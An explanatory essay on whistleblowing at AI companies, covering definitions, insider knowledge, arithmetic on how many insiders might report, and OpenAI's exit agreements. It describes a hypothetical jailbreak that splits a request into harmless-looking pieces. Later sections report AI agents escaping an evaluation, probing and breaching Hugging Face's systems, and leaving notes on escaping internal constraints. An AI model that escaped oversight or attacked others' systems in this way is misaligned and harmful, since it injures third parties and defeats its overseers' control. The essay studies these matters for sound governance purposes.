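# Whistleblowing at AI companies: how insiders bring safety risks to light, and why so few can

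## What whistleblowing is and the steps it goes through

A whistleblower is someone inside an organisation who reports a wrong or a danger to a person or body that may be able to act on it. Researchers have studied whistleblowing for some forty years, mostly in government agencies and large companies. It became a public question at AI companies in 2024, when current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about serious risks from AI. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the usual reason for paying special attention to these companies, which is that often the only people who know enough to recognise a model's risks are those who helped create it.

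An invented case will help explain the terms. Ruth tests models at a frontier AI company (one that, like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general AI models). Eleven days before a launch, she finds that the new model, which normally refuses to help attack computer networks, will help if the user splits the request into small, harmless-looking pieces. This works in four tries out of ten. Ruth thinks the resulting plan could take down a hospital's systems. A colleague thinks a competent hacker would have worked it out without the model. Her manager thanks her, adds a filter and keeps the launch date. By that evening, Ruth has found a way round the filter.

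Ruth is an insider, meaning a current or former employee, contractor or board member with non-public information about a company. Telling her manager was a disclosure, which means passing on such information to someone inside or outside the company. She could now try the company's internal channel, which is its procedure for reporting concerns, such as a hotline or a board committee. She could also approach an external evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR that tests companies' models or investigates their incidents, or write to a government agency. An insider who reports a wrong or a danger to someone who may be able to act on it is a whistleblower. If the company dismisses, demotes or threatens Ruth for doing this, that is retaliation. Retaliation is illegal only if she made a protected disclosure, one whose content and recipient meet a law's conditions, and it is far from certain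 that hers would qualify.

### Who reports, what, and to whom

*Organizational Dissidence*, by the management researchers Near and Miceli (1985), gives the definition of whistleblowing that scholars use most: the disclosure, by current or former members of an organisation, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to someone who may be able to act on them.

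A whistleblower must be a current or former member of the organisation and must lack the authority to stop the practice. Ruth cannot cancel a product herself, as a chief executive could, so she has to persuade someone who can. Near and Miceli also count people whose job is to report, and mention a Defense Department auditor who said that his superiors had transferred him against his will after he reported a contractor's prices for aircraft parts. Ruth is in much the same position, since the company pays her to find faults. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that an employer may argue that a safety tester who raised a concern was merely doing her job and so made no legally protected disclosure.

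Ruth's report is covered, if at all, by the word "illegitimate" in the definition, which Near and Miceli take from the sociologist Max Weber. An organisation acts legitimately when its members and society accept that it has the authority to act that way. Some firms once made employees buy the firm's products, and the practice lost its legitimacy when employees refused to accept the rule. So a lawful practice can still be a proper subject for whistleblowing, and whether it is one depends largely on who is judging. However, the definition refers to practices, and a test result is not a practice. Ruth objects to the decision to launch despite the result, and the harm she fears has not happened. A definition from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, quoted by Fasterling and Lewis in *Leaks, Legislation and Freedom of Speech*, fits her case better because it covers perceived wrongdoing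 "or the risk thereof".

Scholars disagree most about who must receive the report. Some hold that only a report to outsiders counts as whistleblowing. Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, calls it "a dissenting act of public accusation" and treats disloyalty to the organisation as essential to it. The research group Ethical Systems, in *Internal Reporting*, prefers a separate name for telling someone inside, which is what the great majority of employees do. Near and Miceli include both, partly because nobody had yet shown that the two work differently. The broad usage seems better for following a warning from start to finish. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined thirty whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 and found that half made their first report inside the organisation, while over 80% made their last one outside. A definition limited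 to external reports would leave out the beginning of many of these cases. The sample is small and consists of well-known cases in which the report succeeded, but Beri and Baker note that an earlier empirical study found the same shift from internal to external reporting.

### Leaking, leaving and arguing

Leaking is the act most similar to whistleblowing, and the two are hard to separate cleanly. Fasterling and Lewis, both law professors, describe leaking as giving confidential or unpublished information to somebody else. A leaker may want money or political advantage, or may want to expose wrongdoing. Motive does not distinguish the two, because whistleblowers can have private grievances too. Nor does taking information outside the organisation, because some people report formally to an outside body. The two differ in that leakers usually hide their names, and that leaking is often unlawful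 while many countries protect whistleblowers in specified circumstances. The distinction therefore depends partly on the country, since some permit a disclosure to the press as a last resort and others do not.

If Ruth sends her test transcript anonymously to a newspaper, she is leaking it. She may also be blowing the whistle under Near and Miceli's definition, since they allow anonymity and a newspaper can sometimes get things changed. Fasterling and Lewis would want her to exhaust the internal routes first. Leaks about AI also carry a particular risk because, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, publishing information about a model's dangerous capabilities can make it easier for others to reproduce them. Ruth's transcript carries this risk because others could use her evidence as instructions.

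She could instead resign. The economist Albert O. Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, called the two basic responses to an unsatisfactory organisation exit and voice. Exit means leaving, which ends a person's complicity and can signal that something is wrong. Voice means saying what should change and trying to persuade the others, and it is often harder and more demanding. Whistleblowing is a form of voice. A protest resignation is exit, and if the person leaves quietly, outsiders learn little about the problem. People can do both, in either order. *Listen Closely*, in Public Books, recounts that General James Mattis resigned as US defense secretary in late 2018 over disagreements with the president, refrained from public criticism, and spoke out only in June 2020. When he did speak out, it was hardly whistleblowing, because criticism of a president's public conduct reveals no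 hidden practice.

Insiders who leave a company are still bound by their old promises, and may be asked to make new ones. A confidentiality agreement, or nondisclosure agreement, is a contract that forbids sharing a company's non-public information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticizing the company, even when the criticism is based on public facts. OpenAI made departing employees choose between signing such terms and losing their vested equity, which is company shares, or share-like units, that they had already earned. An employee in that position may be unable to speak out about the company after leaving.

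Open letters are the most public form of voice, but many of them ask for a policy change without disclosing anything. The "right to warn" letter is a borderline case. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the letter's thirteen signatories warned about serious risks and about their companies' cultures, and also asked for stronger legal protection. The warning about company culture draws on inside experience and could count as whistleblowing, but the request for better laws is ordinary advocacy that anyone could sign.

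Near and Miceli also exclude ordinary disagreement at work, such as suggestions for improving practices that an organisation has every right to follow, even if the employee dislikes them. If Ruth had argued that the model's release should wait a month because it writes dull prose, nobody would call her a whistleblower. Her first talk with her manager is harder to classify. Some writers they review count a complaint as whistleblowing only once it goes beyond the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli leave the question open, because telling anyone at all shows that somebody knows about the problem and means to stop it. This is a real difficulty in a company where staff argue about risk every day, because a routine technical remark can become a warning when an employee repeats it after the manager has decided to ignore it.

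### The five steps of a warning

Near and Miceli describe whistleblowing as a process of four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who complained. For AI, it makes sense to add observation as a first step, since few people are in a position to see the danger, and to allow for recipients other than the employer. The process then has five steps: someone observes a danger, judges it serious, decides to report it, reaches a recipient who can check the report and act on it, and bears the consequences.

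Whether someone observes a problem depends mostly on their position. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample worked for the organisation at fault, and at least 90% knew the general scope and nature of what it was doing. A warning fails at this step when nobody runs the test, or when the person who sees the result does not understand it.

The observer next judges whether the activity is wrong. According to Near and Miceli, people are more likely to decide that it is when the evidence is unambiguous and when the activity conflicts with their own values or the organisation's stated standards. Miceli and Near (1985) tested part of this in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, using questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of fifteen organisations. Employees who had seen apparent wrongdoing reported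 it more often if the evidence was convincing and the wrong serious. Ruth's evidence is four successes in ten, and her colleague shrugs. A warning fails at this step when the evidence is unclear enough for the observer to talk herself out of it. Sometimes she would be right to, because managers may have information that she lacks or may weigh the same facts by a different rule.

An observer's decision to report depends on whether she knows where to go, whether she has savings and people to lean on, what she could lose, and whether she expects reporting to work. The last may matter most. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% put effectiveness among their two most important considerations, while about 40% chose protection from retaliation. In their own earlier studies, willingness to complain again was associated with a perceived change in managers' attitudes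 but not closely related to retaliation suffered. Ganz and Koch likewise say the primary deterrent is the belief that nobody will act. These findings suggest that fear doesn't explain everything, though survey answers are weak evidence of motives, and civil servants in 1981 had different jobs from AI company employees. A warning fails at this step when the observer concludes that speaking will change nothing, or that the consequences for her would be too severe.

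A warning must reach someone who can tell whether it is true and has the power to act on it. Fasterling and Lewis recount that the local authority ignored concerns raised by workers and a journalist about the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal before escaping gas killed thousands there in 1984. Judging a warning about AI also takes technical knowledge, and Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives such reports to have technical experts at hand. If a warning fails at this step, the whistleblower may try someone else, which is how an internal complaint becomes an external one.

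The last step is the consequences. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied met with retaliation; the figure is a range because the record is incomplete for some cases. Even after a warning has been received, it can fail if the organisation discredits the whistleblower before anyone has checked the facts. Retaliation also keeps other employees who see it from speaking up, which is known as the chilling effect. Near and Miceli draw on the psychology of learning to explain this: when employees have seen retaliation follow earlier reports, they take the next wrongdoing they notice mainly as a signal to stay out of it.

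### Why AI fits the model badly

Whistleblower laws start from what the Institute for Law & AI calls the core example, in which an employee notices that his employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US federal statute, is typical. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the act may protect employees of publicly traded AI companies who disclose securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of the financial regulator's rules. Past cases mostly fit the core example, and they left evidence such as accounts that could be copied and victims who could be counted. Fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%) were the most common wrongs in Beri and Baker's sample, and in 80% of cases the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event. Where they could establish an end date, the wrongdoing had typically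 lasted about three years.

Ruth has none of this. Launching the model may be perfectly legal, the attack on the hospital may never happen, and two competent people disagree about whether the model makes it more likely. Bullock and Arnold consider a worse case, in which the company also misrepresents its test results in public, and even then they find the illegality "at the very least highly uncertain". The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

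Some laws already protect people who report a danger even when nobody has broken a rule. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), which comments on a California policy report, lists such laws for federal employees, railroad workers and everyone employed in Illinois. Lawmakers who want similar protection for AI workers could copy their wording, and California has since protected some reports of catastrophic risk.

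Several of these laws require a "substantial and specific danger". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that many AI risks might not meet that test, because their nature and timing are hard to specify in advance and experts disagree widely about them. It cites an alternative proposal, which would protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure makes a catastrophe less likely. Bullock and Arnold are more cautious. They accept that the federal bill they support would probably not cover highly speculative fears, and they worry that too broad a law would let disgruntled employees take trade secrets to a competitor.

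How much this matters depends on the kind of warning. Ruth has a transcript and a success rate, which can fairly be called "specific". A colleague who believes that next year's model will learn to deceive its testers has only an argument, though his warning may be more important than hers.

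## What insiders know and why so few can warn

Ruth found the fault because the company let her use the model eleven days before the public could. Insiders learn most of what they know about AI risk the same way, through ordinary work that outsiders see late or never.

### What employees can see

Employees can sometimes use a model for months before its release. They also see test results before anyone decides which to publish. Ruth's company may publish a report on how the model handles requests for help with cyberattacks, but it will probably describe the version with the filter. Readers could not tell how often the earlier version had helped, or that Ruth had got past the filter.

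Employees also know much more than outsiders about how a company trains its models to behave well, what tends to go wrong and how the company deals with it. Buck Shlegeris (2026), in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, considers this insiders' most important knowledge. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are untrustworthy. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, and he thinks the public knows very little about how the companies do it. One reader of his post objected that OpenAI and Anthropic have both written about the subject. Still, the details could matter a good deal to someone trying to work out whether a model is scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

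Insiders are often the first to learn of security lapses. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) accessing the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company described this three months later in a technical report on a much more serious incident.

Shlegeris would also like to know how the people in charge react to evidence that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and whether they would decide well under pressure. He points out that their behaviour is hard to judge from outside, though not exactly secret, and may differ between companies. It also leaves little evidence. Unless somebody wrote down Ruth's conversation with her manager, she can offer only her own account of it.

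Companies keep some information within particular teams, so one team may know of a danger that another has never heard of. Apart from gossip, employees must also wait for news of other companies. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway between that of a well-informed outside researcher and that of the company's chief executive.

### How much inside access is worth

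Shlegeris estimates the gap between what insiders and outsiders know at 2.5 months. If his only purpose were to learn things that help AI turn out well, he would value the private information that normally comes with a job at a frontier AI company as much as knowing today everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now.

The number depends heavily on who is asking. Shlegeris talks to company researchers all the time. Those he knows through safety work mostly tell him things their employers would not mind, and now and then somebody else lets slip what sounds like a real secret. A civil servant who follows AI through the newspapers would presumably need a much larger *n*. Shlegeris admits he is not very sure of the figure. It is similar to the median view of the AI company staff he has asked, but he would like someone to do a proper survey.

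His two longest examples are well over 2.5 months. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. During that time, outsiders would have liked to know how much more intelligent the model was than they might have expected. The company also kept o1, which was much better than earlier models in some areas, secret for ten months. Shlegeris counts from November 2023, when the project already existed under the name Q*, to the release in September 2024.

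He thinks such long delays had become less common by the time he wrote, because competition pushes companies to release a model soon after testing it. Even when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, it published test results one month after it began using the model internally. Insiders can also misjudge what they have, as when the public's response to ChatGPT surprised the people who had worked on it.

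Shlegeris gives the least weight to secrets about algorithms. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before Google DeepMind published them. Outsiders could have used those laws to forecast progress. But he doubts that many secrets this important remain, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, are not that far behind the best closed ones.

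Readers of Shlegeris's post disagreed with him in both directions. One said that employees may work on an idea for years before the company knows whether it will succeed, and that hearing about such work is far more informative than following public discussion. Another argued that employees learn by running their own experiments, so even complete access to a company's files would be a poor substitute for working there. But a reader also suggested that working at an AI company can make people understand less, because employees who are sure they hold the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it.

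Shlegeris expected the gap to shrink for a while under competition and then possibly grow a great deal. If one company's models became good enough to speed up its own research, and the company pulled clearly ahead, it would have less reason to release its best model and could keep it for internal work. Staff might also gossip less. Research would move faster, so a delay of two and a half months would leave outsiders further behind than it does now. Laws can help narrow the gap, and Shlegeris mentions California's SB 53, which makes companies report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. His estimate predates November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. If her sources are right, the gap has already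 begun to widen.

### The scarcity argument

An information gap would matter less if a great many people stood on the inner side of it and felt free to talk. The scarcity argument holds that they do not. It has five premises:

1. Some dangers show only from inside a company.
2. Seeing them takes both access and expertise.
3. Few people have both.
4. Fewer still will speak.
5. Speaking usually ends the speaker's access.

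If all this is true, some dangers have only a handful of possible whistleblowers, and each of them can usually warn only once.

*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* argues that protecting whistleblowers reduces "information asymmetry", the advantage a company has over the public in knowing about its own products. This assumes that dangers are visible from inside the company. Bullock and Arnold say that often only a model's creators know enough to recognise its risks, so expertise matters too. Both claims allow that outsiders can find some risks. The stronger claim, that only insiders can find them, is more likely to be wrong.

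*Researchers United*, a Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, claims that few people have the expertise. An accomplished AI technologist once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That figure is hearsay, and the commentary acknowledges that the number has grown. The figure also counts people who can build a model, rather than people who can recognise a danger in one. Ruth found the fault in a frontier model even though she could not build one. More people must be able to recognise a danger than to build the system, though how many more depends on the danger. A missing lock on a server is easier to spot than a subtle change in how a model reasons.

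The best evidence on why insiders are unwilling to speak comes from Beri and Baker. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report each appeared in between 40% and 80% of their thirty cases. The sample leaves out colleagues who stayed silent, who may well have felt these deterrents more strongly. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) adds that today's technology workers are also under pressure from their employers' surveillance and the size of the salaries they could lose.

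Nobody seems to have measured how often speaking up ends a person's access to inside information. Beri and Baker found that whistleblowing harmed the career prospects of 43% to 57% of their sample, which is a related but different measure. An employer can move someone to a harmless project at full pay, ending her access to information about the danger without visibly damaging her career. A person can also lose the job and do well afterwards. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, concludes from its own case studies that personal outcomes are "not universally negative", since many of these people have founded non-profit organisations or continued to work in the field. People who leave keep their expertise, but they no longer learn about the company's newest model from the inside.

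*Researchers United* comes closest to joining the premises together, and describes AI staff as "society's first line of defense and its last". Yet it draws a hopeful conclusion from their scarcity, arguing that staff have unusual power over their employers because they are hard to replace. It notes that they have pushed back against military contracts, and that when a board dismissed its chief executive, employees threatened to leave together and got him back. This is a good objection to the gloomier version of the argument, since an employer harms itself when it retaliates against a scarce researcher. But the power the paper describes belongs mostly to employees who act as a group. It concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a model, and that those who resign are replaced. A company may also find it easier to part with a tester who delays launches than with a researcher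 who makes the next model better.

### How many people could report one danger

In 2026 Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said on Twitter that she and 1,385 others had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to pace AI development. In the post, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, she guessed that the signers made up about 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier AI companies. That implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees, and the calculation below uses 15,000.

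The shares below are assumptions, picked to give round numbers. Suppose a third of the 15,000, or 5,000 people, work at the company where a particular danger arises. If one in 25 of them can open the relevant test results, 200 people have access. If one in ten of those understands the results well enough to see the danger, 20 people know about it. Suppose each of the 20 has a 5% chance of reporting it to someone who can act.

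If 20 people know about a danger and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, there will be one report on average. But if they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one reports the danger is about 64%. In general, if *n* people decide independently and each has a chance *p* of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

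If the company restricts the test results to 50 people instead of 200, perhaps because it reasonably fears theft, only five people will understand the danger. The chance of a report then falls to 23%, even though nobody has threatened anyone and each employee is as willing to speak as before. To bring the chance back to 64%, each of the five would need about an 18% chance of reporting. Tighter security can therefore undo a large improvement in people's willingness to speak.

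The same formula applies to false alarms. If each of 20 people has a 5% chance of misreading a harmless result and raising the alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. A large pool of potential whistleblowers is therefore useful only if the people who receive their reports can tell good ones from bad.

The weakest assumption is independence. Twenty colleagues share an employer and hear the same stories about what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose that half the time the mood is relaxed and each person has a 10% chance of reporting, while the other half everyone has just watched a colleague lose her job and nobody will report anything. The average chance per person is still 5%, but the chance of at least one report changes:

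| People who know of the danger | They decide independently | They share the same fear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

If people decide independently, a large enough group makes a report nearly certain. When they share the same fear, the chance never rises above 50% in this example, because in the bad half of cases everyone is afraid, however many people there are, so extra witnesses help much less than they seem to. But a company that removed the fear would change everyone's behaviour together. If each of the 20 people always had a 10% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 88%.

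People also wait for one another. If five employees are each willing to speak second but not first, none of them speaks. GIJN calls this the first-mover problem and describes a non-profit service, Psst.org, that tries to solve it. An insider can deposit information in a digital safe without becoming a public whistleblower, and the service can bring together people who have the same concern.

Willingness may also be very uneven. An average of 5% across 20 people could mean that two of them each have a 50% chance of speaking and the other 18 never would. The chance of a report is then 75%, which is higher than if all 20 were equally willing, but it drops to zero if those two leave.

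### Ten worried employees

Insiders may also be able to help without reporting, which the arithmetic leaves out. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) considers what a few worried employees could achieve by staying at work and keeping fairly quiet. He imagines a company that is in a great hurry and occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously. The ten employees who do take it seriously have little political influence, and must make it easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them.

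Shlegeris gives the ten people three jobs. They can collect concrete evidence of danger, which might persuade others in the company to do more. They can put in place safety measures that make a model less likely to escape or cause some other disaster. And they can do research towards a model that people could reasonably trust with further work. They have to use few resources, and he sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. They must also make almost no extra work for anyone else, because colleagues will undo a safety measure that slows them down. Researchers outside the company can help by developing methods that fit these limits.

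He thinks that ten such people could substantially reduce the risk if they were very thoughtful. Several readers thought this far too hopeful. One, drawing on experience at Google, argued that almost every useful safety measure disrupts someone else's work, though he allowed that the team might check records of the company's internal use of its models after the fact. He also thought the team was more likely to get 0.3% of the computing power than 3%, since a company would be unlikely to give much to work it did not value. Some readers agreed that the result would depend on who the ten people were. Ten researchers chosen at random might achieve little, while a group with some talent for office politics could do more.

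Another reader worried that companies would stop information passing between teams. The ten people could then no longer inspect risky work themselves and would have to ask somebody in each team to do it. The Google commenter replied that this can happen without anyone intending it, because information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people unless someone works hard to prevent that. Either way, a potential whistleblower is likely to hold one piece of a problem and not know who has the others. The reader who raised the worry also imagined an extreme case in which AI does so much of the work that a tiny trusted group can run the most important project in secret. The 20 people in the worked example might then be three, all chosen by the chief executive.

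Hiring could also shrink this group. If managers come to believe that people who worry about misalignment constantly cause problems, they may stop hiring them. Worried people may also turn down the job. The company would still employ just as many experts with access to the test results, but it would have lost the few with a real chance of speaking up.

One reader observed that whistleblowing and anonymous leaking would go well with concrete evidence of risk. This seems right, because the evidence that the ten people collect for their managers is also what a regulator would want to see if the managers ignored it. That gives a careless company a reason to discourage them from collecting it, and another reader expected such a company to block the research or its publication.

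### Staying or leaving

A reader suggested to Shlegeris that if ten worried employees are much better than none, they should not resign in protest. Shlegeris answered that he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where he thought one person mattered far less because so many others would try to introduce reasonable safety measures. Most of the people he had talked to who had left did so because they found the work very unpleasant and believed they could do better research elsewhere, not in protest.

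Others in the discussion remembered the departures differently. One thought that only one or two safety staff had resigned over safety policies, while another counted about six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A former OpenAI employee wrote that he had left partly because he found the company's leadership untrustworthy, which he regarded as separate from its safety policies. If the policies had been his reason, he wrote, he would have tried harder to learn what security measures the company had and made specific objections before leaving. Outsiders who see only the resignation cannot easily tell these motives apart. Some people may also prefer to cite safety when the real problem was their performance.

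The reasons to stay are influence and access. Ruth can test the next filter only while she works there, and if she leaves, her replacement may be less stubborn. But employees can easily overestimate their influence. Someone whose objections have changed nothing in two years may tell herself that the next one will. A person who has already decided to leave has less to fear from dismissal, though her confidentiality agreement still binds her. Her resignation can also be a signal, as Hirschman pointed out.

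If Shlegeris is right that inside access puts someone about 2.5 months ahead, then within about three months of an employee's departure, a well-connected outsider may know much of what she knows about the technology. Her knowledge of how the company's leaders behaved will stay useful for longer. An employee who wants to warn about a particular model therefore has good reason to do it before leaving or soon after, while one who wants to describe a pattern of bad decisions has more time.

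### Whether outsiders can manage without insiders

Shlegeris's estimate is also an objection to the scarcity argument. If a job at a frontier AI company gives someone only 2.5 months of foresight, outsiders will soon learn most of what matters, and society can get by without many whistleblowers. Shlegeris himself felt he knew enough as an outsider to make reasonable decisions.

That may be true for a researcher choosing what to study, but it applies less well to a warning. The estimate covers the total value of everything an employee learns, most of which has nothing to do with any particular danger, while a whistleblower usually has one fact to report. Ruth has eleven days until the launch. An official who hears about her result 2.5 months from now will hear about it more than two months after that. If the company never publishes the result, a crystal ball may not show it at all. The estimate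 also counts rumours among the things an outsider would know in 2.5 months, and many of those rumours start with employees. The number is so low partly because insiders already pass information out. If they stopped, outsiders would learn less and the number would rise.

A harder test is a break-in in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not yet know whose system it was. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, found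 evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by CTech, that OpenAI had realised its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face's post.

Outsiders continued to uncover what OpenAI's systems had done. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, another Reuters report, published in The Straits Times, describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that the agents had been testing Hugging Face's defences as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity seemed to go beyond the company's account. Two people familiar with a separate incident, which affected the software repository RubyGems, said that OpenAI's employees learned of their own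 system's part in it from an outside safety group, the Nightingale Collective.

These cases are strong evidence that outsiders can discover dangers at AI companies. Here they discovered the harm before the company understood its own part in it. They could do so because an intrusion leaves traces on the victim's machines, which the victim is free to examine and talk about. Ruth's loophole, however, leaves no trace outside the company until somebody uses it. Even in the Hugging Face case, some of the early signs were visible only at OpenAI. One team had seen agents reaching the internet in late May, and on 27 June on-call staff received an alert about suspicious activity, investigated it and decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to a faster response.

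A better whistleblower law might not have changed that. The staff on call had access, and presumably expertise, and they judged that the alert did not justify stopping. An employee who does not think she has seen a danger has nothing to report, even if she feels safe speaking up. The argument about why so few insiders warn mostly concerns people who know and stay silent, but it should also cover people who see the evidence and misread it. The opening premise is more defensible as the claim that some dangers are visible *first* to insiders, while they are still easy to stop.

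Insiders did add to what the public knew about the break-in, though late. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that an agent had left notes in OpenAI's systems, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. Hugging Face could not have found those notes on its own servers. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the attack, and settling that would require access to OpenAI's records.

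## What keeps employees silent

An employee who sees a danger may already have promised not to talk about it. Ruth signed a confidentiality agreement with her other hiring papers, when she wanted the job and had nothing to disclose. The Institute for Law & AI observes that very few people seriously consider turning down a job over such a document. Some laws override these agreements, and US courts sometimes refuse to enforce them against genuine whistleblowers. But an agreement that would fail in court can still keep Ruth quiet, because she can't be sure beforehand how a court would rule. Even with a nine in ten chance of winning, she would have to pay a lawyer and might spend a year or more as a defendant against a much richer opponent.

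### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had also been demanding that departing employees promise not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published by Vox, described an exit agreement that also forbade them to admit it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Futurism quotes Piper's estimate that this equity was "likely worth millions of dollars".

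OpenAI tied employees' equity to their silence through several documents. It granted staff share-like units under contracts called unit grant agreements. OpenAI later told departing employees by letter that section 4 of those contracts required them to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, but the company acknowledged in a later memo, seen by CNBC, that its release also contained the non-disparagement clause. Employees had therefore accepted the condition when they received the units, possibly years before they saw what they would have to promise. Some had only a week to decide whether to sign, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*.

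OpenAI's exit agreement covered even public facts because its non-disparagement clause protected the company's reputation, which a well-known fact can damage as much as a secret can. A confidentiality agreement protects information, so it has little to protect once that information is public. A former employee who said she agreed with a newspaper article criticizing OpenAI's safety record would have revealed nothing, but she could still have broken her exit agreement.

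Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign the agreement when he left in 2024, and said publicly that he had given up his equity by refusing. His statement helped expose the agreements, because people who had signed could not even confirm that they existed. Piper's reporting also relied on leaked documents and anonymous former employees.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he said he was genuinely embarrassed and wrote of the equity provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". A few days later Vox published documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Business Insider reports that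 Altman had signed papers dated 10 April 2023 for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, and that Piper read several passages in them as giving the company almost arbitrary power over that equity. His signature shows that he approved the papers, but it doesn't prove that he had read those passages or knew how his staff used them when people left.

Altman may well be right that OpenAI never took anyone's units, but a company rarely has to carry out a threat when nearly everyone complies. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

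On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reported that a spokesperson apologised for changing the language so late. The company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the old ones. Quartz quotes an exception for mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered a majority of past employees.

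These promises dealt with criticism and equity, but former employees still had a duty to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret. The promises did not bind any other company, and Bullock and Arnold point out that the law that had let OpenAI propose such terms had not changed.

It is hard to know how much the agreements kept from the public. When Kokotajlo and others published their "right to warn" letter that June, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accusations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press coverage was about Microsoft, which some staff suspected of adding a new GPT-4 model to Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Microsoft denied this. According to the letter, agreements signed as a condition of employment prevented the group from saying more. That could be true, but people with nothing worse to report would have made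 equally thin accusations, and nobody outside the company could tell which was the case.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial regulator, has a rule against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. In 2024 one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint that the company had broken this rule. On 1 July they then wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, asking him to enforce the rule swiftly and aggressively, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

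The whistleblowers' main legal argument was that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. The wording of a contract can itself violate the rule against impeding such reports, so they did not need to show that any model was dangerous or that OpenAI had ever sued anyone.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) is a press release from a law firm that specialises in whistleblower cases. It makes the broader claim that the contracts are illegal and stopped employees from taking legitimate concerns about AI safety to federal regulators. A securities rule could help with only some of those concerns. Ruth's loophole, for example, would interest the SEC mainly if her company had misled its investors about it.

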